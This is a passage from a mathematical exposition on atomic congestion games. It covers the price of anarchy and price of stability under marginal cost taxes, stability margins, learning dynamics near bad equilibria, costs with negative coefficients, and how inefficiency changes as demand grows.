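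Counting the tax would change its figures substantially. In the three-player game where the marginal cost tax gives a ratio of 3, each player's resource cost is 4.5 in the bad equilibrium and 1.5 in the optimum. With the tax included, each player pays 6.5 in the bad equilibrium, and the ratio becomes 4.33. The price of stability would also rise above 1. If many players can use only one resource, with cost x^d, the marginal cost tax brings their total payments close to d + 1 times the resource cost.

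The mechanism's upper bounds still hold under the convention for taxes, because leaving out the raised costs can only lower the cost of an equilibrium, but they may be far from exact there. The bound (d+1)/β for a correct prediction is the same under both conventions, because the predicted arrangement triggers no raised costs. At β = d + 1, the mechanism matches the marginal cost tax's price of stability of 1 without payments. However, it needs a correct prediction of the players and their strategies, while the tax needs only each resource's cost function.

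## Whether worst-case values describe likely outcomes, 2023 to 2026

For linear costs without taxes, the price of anarchy is 2.5 and the price of stability is 1.577, but no single game has both values, because any game whose worst equilibrium costs 2.5 times the optimum also has an optimal equilibrium. Work published between 2023 and 2026 also found that players lose nothing by leaving a worst-case equilibrium, and that players who adjust their choices gradually tend to move away from it. The exact values still hold, but these findings limit what they predict about actual play.

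### Both values in one game

In the 2023 revision of their paper, Chandan and colleagues prove that if a particular game with linear costs has price of anarchy τ, its best equilibrium costs at most 13/3 − 4τ/3 times the optimum.

The proof compares three arrangements. For c(x) = x, let x be a resource's load in the worst equilibrium, y its load in the optimum, and z its load in an equilibrium whose potential P is no higher than the optimum's. Three inequalities hold:

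Σ x² ≤ Σ (xy + y) (no player gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum),

Σ x² ≤ Σ (xz + z) (no player gains by switching to their strategy in the other equilibrium),

Σ (z² + z) ≤ Σ (y² + y) (potential).

Adding the first two and 3/2 times the third gives Σ z² ≤ (13/3)·Σ y² − (4/3)·Σ x², provided that every resource satisfies

4x² + 3z² + 17y² − 6xz − 6xy + 3z − 15y ≥ 0.

For y = 1, the left side falls to −1 at x = 3/2 and z = 1, but it is never negative when x and z are whole numbers. For every other whole number y, it is never negative, even when x and z are not whole numbers. Dividing by the optimum's cost gives the bound.

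At τ = 5/2 the bound is 1. The three-player cyclic game is consistent with this because its optimum is also an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone from the pair to the triple would raise their cost from 2 to 6. The best equilibrium costs at most 1.13 times the optimum for τ = 2.4 and at most 1.4 times for τ = 2.2. Below about τ = 2.07, the formula does not improve on the general limit of 1.577.

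For quadratic costs, the corresponding bound is 151/36 − τ/3. The proof uses the same three comparisons, with weights 1/8, 29/72 and 35/9. The bound is again 1 at the largest possible τ, 115/12, and it is lower than the general limit of 2.361 when τ exceeds 5.5. For example, a quadratic game with a price of anarchy of 8 has an equilibrium that costs at most 1.53 times the optimum.

A mediator who can propose an equilibrium is therefore especially useful in the games with the worst equilibria. This depends on there being no taxes. Under the best local tax for linear costs, the only equilibrium of the crowding game from the previous section is close to the worst case. A planner who adopts that tax lowers the worst case but can no longer be sure that a worst-case game also has a good equilibrium.

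### Random games

Chandan and colleagues also generated 100,000 random games, each with 4 players and 10 resources. The cost of each resource was its load times a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each player had three strategies of one or two randomly chosen resources. The researchers computed all pure equilibria and the optimum for every game. All the games were well below the worst case, and those with a high price of anarchy had a low price of stability, consistent with the bound.

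A worst-case game could hardly have turned up in this sample. The four-player road network of Awerbuch and colleagues has strategies of the right size, so the random procedure can produce its structure. Suppose the roads U–V, U–W, V–W and W–V have coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. The detours form an equilibrium only if

2a₂ + a₄ ≤ 3a₁, 2a₁ + a₃ ≤ 3a₂, a₂ ≤ a₃ and a₁ ≤ a₄.

Together these conditions force all four coefficients to be equal, and the chance of drawing four equal numbers from a continuous range is zero. The experiment shows that the worst case is rare among games with random coefficients, but it is weaker evidence about real networks, whose routes and costs are not random.

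### The stability margin

A 2026 paper by Colton Hill, Brandon Collins and Philip Brown, *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, measures how strong players' incentives are to stay in a bad equilibrium. Its stability margin S is the sum of the cost increases each player would face by switching alone to their strategy in the optimum, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. If a game has several worst equilibria or several optima, S is the largest value among them. With taxes, the increases include the taxes but the social cost does not.

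A larger margin limits the inefficiency. By the definition of S, the players' costs after switching add up to 1 + S times the equilibrium's cost. Smoothness bounds the same sum by λ times the optimum's cost plus μ times the equilibrium's, so

price of anarchy ≤ λ / (1 − μ + S).

J. H. Seaton and Brown published this bound in 2023 for games without taxes. Hill, Collins and Brown replace it with a linear program that also covers local taxes. The program groups resources by which players use them only in the equilibrium, only in the optimum, or in both. Its unknowns are the total cost coefficients of each type of resource. It fixes the equilibrium's cost at 1 and minimizes the optimum's cost, requiring that no player gains by switching and that the total loss from switching is at least S. One divided by the minimum is an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

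Each player has four possible relations to a resource, so the program grows exponentially with the number of players. With eight players and cubic costs, it has 262,140 unknowns.

Hill and colleagues solved that case for values of S from 0 to 1, without a tax and with the marginal cost tax, the best constant local tax and the best local tax. All four bounds fall as S rises, and at S = 0 they are no higher than the general values of 41.54, 57.36, 18.36 and 15.55, respectively. Without a tax, substituting the smoothness constants for cubic costs into the 2023 bound gives 1,163/(28 + 65S), which is 33.7 at S = 0.1 and 19.2 at S = 0.5.

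At larger margins the linear program improves on this bound, because the constants that are best for S = 0 are no longer best. At S = 1 those constants give 12.5, while λ = 101/15 and μ = 19/15 give 9.18. The second pair can't be used at S = 0, where μ must be below 1. Hill and colleagues left open whether their program's bound is exact. For linear costs without taxes, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give 5/(2 + 3S), and variants of the three-player cyclic game attain this value for every S from 0 up to 1.

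In those variants, each g-resource costs a·x, with a at least 1, and each h-resource costs x. Staying with the triple costs a + 4 and switching to the pair costs 2a + 3, so the margin S is (a − 1)/(a + 4). The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is (a + 4)/(a + 1), or 5/(2 + 3S).

Hill and colleagues prove that in any game that attains the price of anarchy for its class, with or without a local tax, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their strategy in the optimum. Their proof uses linear programming duality, but there is also a direct argument. Suppose each player has only those two strategies, and one player strictly prefers their equilibrium strategy. We can then add a new resource to that strategy, with a positive cost small enough that the player still doesn't switch. This raises the equilibrium's cost but not the optimum's, so the ratio exceeds the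 maximum for the class, which is a contradiction.

Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case games need fine tuning and are therefore unlikely, but their theorem applies only to games that attain the maximum exactly. In the cyclic game with a = 1.1, each player strictly prefers the bad equilibrium, because staying costs 5.1 and switching costs 5.2, and the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is still 2.43. However, an equilibrium cannot be both very inefficient and much better for each player than switching.

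### Players who learn gradually

Piliouras and colleagues ask whether players who learn would ever arrive at a worst-case equilibrium. In the three-player cyclic game, let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that players 2 and 3 choose their pairs. The triple then costs player 1 on average

2(q₂ + q₃)

more than the pair. The two are equally good only if both of the others are certain to choose their triples. With any doubt, however small, the pair is better.

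The potential P supports the same conclusion. It is 12 when all three players choose their triples, stays at 12 when one of them switches to the pair, and falls to 10 and then 6 as the other two follow. No outcome has a higher potential than the bad equilibrium. Many learning processes steadily lower the potential, such as the replicator dynamic, in which a player's probability of choosing a strategy grows when its expected cost is below that player's average. If every strategy starts with a positive probability, these processes move away from the bad equilibrium and never return.

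In the road network of Awerbuch and colleagues, if the traveller from V to W starts to favour the direct road, the road U–W becomes emptier and the detour becomes more attractive to the traveller from U to V. Shifts in other directions make the detours less attractive. The bad equilibrium is a saddle point. Play may slow down near it, but Piliouras and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of smooth learning processes, the starting points that lead to it have probability zero.

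These results depend on exact indifference. Raising the coefficient a of the g-resources above 1 makes the bad equilibrium strict, and learners who start close enough to it will settle there. Player 1 then prefers the triple as long as q₂ + q₃ is below (a − 1)/(a + 1).

| Cost of each g-resource | Equilibrium cost / optimal cost | Stability margin S | Triple preferred if q₂ + q₃ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
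| x | 2.50 | 0 | never |
| 1.1x | 2.43 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 1.5x | 2.20 | 0.091 | 0.20 |
| 2x | 2.00 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| 3x | 1.75 | 0.286 | 0.50 |

Piliouras and colleagues accept that a small change to the costs can make the bad equilibrium stable, but point out that learners then reach it from only a negligible range of starting points. In this family of games, that is true when the ratio is near 2.5. At a ratio of 2, learners reach the bad equilibrium if each starts with less than a one-in-six chance of choosing the pair. If each starts with a one-half chance, they reach the optimum for every value of a.

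### Costs with negative coefficients

The exact values assume that cost functions have no negative coefficients. Piliouras and colleagues argue that this excludes realistic costs. Suppose a machine takes 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for every further task, because it has to cool down in between. With x tasks the delay is 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive for every load but has a negative constant term. Curves that researchers fit to traffic data can also have negative coefficients.

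Such costs can raise the price of anarchy without making it infinite. When resource costs are multiples of 2x − 1, the resource inequality holds with μ = 2/5 and λ = 13/5, and the price of anarchy is exactly 13/3 ≈ 4.33. The three-player cyclic game reaches this value if the g-resources have half the cost of the h-resources.

No bound holds for the class of all linear costs that are positive and increasing on the possible loads. Piliouras and colleagues prove this with a game of two players and four resources arranged in a two-by-two grid. Player 1 chooses a row and uses both resources in it, and player 2 does the same with a column. The players always share the resource where the row and column cross, and each uses one other resource alone.

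Each resource costs a lone user the same small amount, δ. The costs for two users are such that each player's total cost is as follows, where w is any number above 1:

| | Player 2: left column | Player 2: right column |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top row | w + 1 | w |
| Player 1: bottom row | 1 | w + 1 |

With w = 10 and δ = 0.1, for example, the top-right resource costs 9.8x − 9.7 and the bottom-left one costs 0.8x − 0.7. Top row with right column is an equilibrium because either player would raise their cost from 10 to 11 by switching. Bottom row with left column is also an equilibrium, with a cost of 1 each. The ratio between the costs of the two equilibria is w, which can be arbitrarily large.

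This bad equilibrium is strict, so the instability argument does not rule it out. Piliouras and colleagues therefore calculate how often learners would reach it under the replicator dynamic from uniformly random starting probabilities. For w = 2, about 74 percent of starting points lead to the good equilibrium, and the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. For every w, the average cost is less than twice the optimum, because fewer starting points lead to the bad equilibrium as its cost rises.

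But this average is also unbounded over the wider class of costs. In the game with w = 2, for example, lowering the cost of each resource by 0.495 subtracts 0.99 from each player's cost in every arrangement, and δ can be chosen so that all costs stay positive and increasing. Players compare only differences in cost, so they behave as before. The good equilibrium now costs each player 0.01 and the bad one 1.01, a ratio of 101, and the average over starting points is about 27 times the optimum.

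A ratio of costs is meaningful only if a value of zero means no cost. Travel time meets this condition, so subtracting a constant from it would misstate the delay. A fitted or rescaled score may not, and then no ratio, including 5/2, reliably describes the loss.

### What the guarantees still cover

The price of anarchy is an upper limit on inefficiency, and it holds even when the equilibria that attain it are unstable. The smoothness proof also covers players whose regret vanishes, even if they never settle on an equilibrium. In the cyclic game, learners who move away from the bad equilibrium do better than the guarantee.

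The instability results undermine the use of 5/2 as a forecast, because they show that gradual learners almost never incur the worst-case cost in the standard worst-case games. They do not establish how large the ratio can be at an equilibrium that attracts a substantial share of starting points, but the variants of the cyclic game show that it can be well above 1.

Vanishing regret is also a weak requirement because it allows players to keep choosing a strategy that is always worse than another. Piliouras and colleagues describe two players who choose between two roads, each with a cost equal to its load, and who can also add a useless resource with a small cost ε. The players alternate so that they never share a road, and both always add the useless resource. Each has a cost of 1 + ε, while committing to one road would cost 3/2 on average, so neither has any regret if ε is below 1/2. Yet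 both could always save ε by dropping the useless resource. Learning algorithms can sustain this pattern, but they have to be designed for it. The cost guarantee still holds, since the players' cost is only 1 + ε times the optimum.

The guarantee does not apply when players' regret does not vanish. Suppose infinitely many tiny players choose between two roads with cost x^d. Piliouras and colleagues prove that if the players follow a standard learning rule with a large fixed step, meaning they react strongly to recent costs, play swings between the two roads forever. As the step grows, the average cost approaches 2^d times the optimum. For cubic costs that is 8, compared with a price of anarchy of about 1.9 for tiny players. Regret stays large because nearly everyone is on the same road each day, so a driver who always stayed on one road would avoid the crowd half the time. Play converges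 if the step is small enough, but the step must be smaller when more congestion is possible.

The objection about negative coefficients is about which costs the values cover, so anyone who uses 5/2 or 41.54 has to check that their costs belong to the class. Roughgarden's theorem still applies to other costs that are never negative and never fall with load, and the same calculation gives the exact value for each particular set of cost functions, as it does for 2x − 1. However, no single number covers all positive, increasing linear costs.

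### A fixed network with growing demand

The exact values are worst cases over all networks and all numbers of players. On a fixed network, the ratio usually behaves differently as players are added. *A sensitivity analysis for the price of anarchy in non-atomic congestion games* (2020) reviews studies of road networks with real traffic data, in which each driver has a negligible effect. In these studies, the ratio starts at 1, rises with some oscillations as total demand grows, and eventually returns to 1. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini proved the return to 1 for networks with a single origin and destination in 2016, and later work extended it to all networks for a wide range of cost functions that includes polynomials.

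Two roads show the pattern. Road A has a cost equal to its load, and road B always costs 100.

| Cars | Social cost of the worst equilibrium | Social cost of the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 97,500 | 1.03 |

With few cars, road A is best for everyone. With very many, most have to use road B anyway, and the waste on road A is a small part of the total.

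The proofs for tiny players rely on all equilibria of a game having the same cost. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) points out that players of finite size therefore need an analysis of their own. For a network with R resources whose cost equals their load, a short argument is enough. Start from the usual condition Σ x² ≤ Σ xy + Σ y, and let ρ² be the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ xy is at most ρ times the optimum's cost. With N players the loads in the optimum add up to at least N, so Σ y is at most R/N times the optimum's cost. This gives ρ² ≤ ρ + R/N, and hence

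ratio ≤ (1 + R/N)².

With 10 resources and 1,000 players, no equilibrium costs more than 1.0201 times the optimum. The three-player cyclic game loses its bad equilibrium when each player is replaced by two. If all six players used their triples, each would have a cost of 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 and could reduce it to 3 + 5 = 8 by switching to the pair.

Whether the price of anarchy returns to 1 depends on how fast costs grow. Kannan, Busch and Spirakis (2013) prove in *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games* that, for every cost function in a large family of functions that grow faster than any polynomial, some games on a fixed set of resources have a price of anarchy that rises without limit as players arrive. An example with cost 2^x needs only three resources. It has 3m players in three equal groups, one for each resource, and each player uses either their group's resource or both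 of the others. If all players use their group's resource, each resource has m users and each player's cost is 2^m. If all use the other two, each resource has 2m users and each player's cost is 2·2^(2m) = 2^(2m+1). This second outcome is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to their group's resource would have the same cost.

The crowded arrangement costs 2^(m+1) times as much as the one in which all players use their own resource. The ratio is at least 4 with three players, 8 with six and 2,048 with thirty. If the three resources had cost x instead, each player in the crowded arrangement would have a cost of 4m and could reduce it to 2m + 1 by switching, so the arrangement would not be an equilibrium for any m.
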